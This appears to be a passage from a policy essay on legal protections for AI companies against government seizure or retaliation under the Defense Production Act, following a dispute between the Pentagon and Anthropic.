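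Some Democrats wanted to protect AI companies from retaliation after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. On 2 March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, announced an amendment to the Defense Production Act. According to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), it would stop federal agencies from punishing AI companies over disputes. His office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026) describes it as covering developers of high-risk technologies. Retaliation would be hard to prove, because an agency can nearly always give another reason for dropping a supplier.

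Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that sustains it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Fear of losing the act might restrain an administration that needed it for munitions. That fear would probably restrain a president less during a war, when few members of Congress would want to let the act expire.

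Judicial review would help companies only if courts acted quickly. H.R. 7688 would send all lawsuits over the act to the appeals court in Washington, which would save time and avoid conflicting rulings like those in Anthropic's two cases. But companies could no longer sue first in a court like the one in San Francisco that ruled for Anthropic, and judges in Washington might be reluctant to interfere during a war.

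A return clause could require the government to give property back by a fixed date. Congress would most likely put such a clause in a new war powers law. For AI, the clause would have to cover copies of models as well as buildings and chips. It could require agencies to delete their copies and let an independent inspector check that they had done so.

If China were still a threat, officials could reasonably object to deleting a model that ran air defences. Even if they agreed, the lab could never be sure that no copy remained. A paid licence with agreed uses and an end date might be a better compromise. It would give the armed forces time to replace the model, and the lab could go to court if they kept using it after the licence expired.
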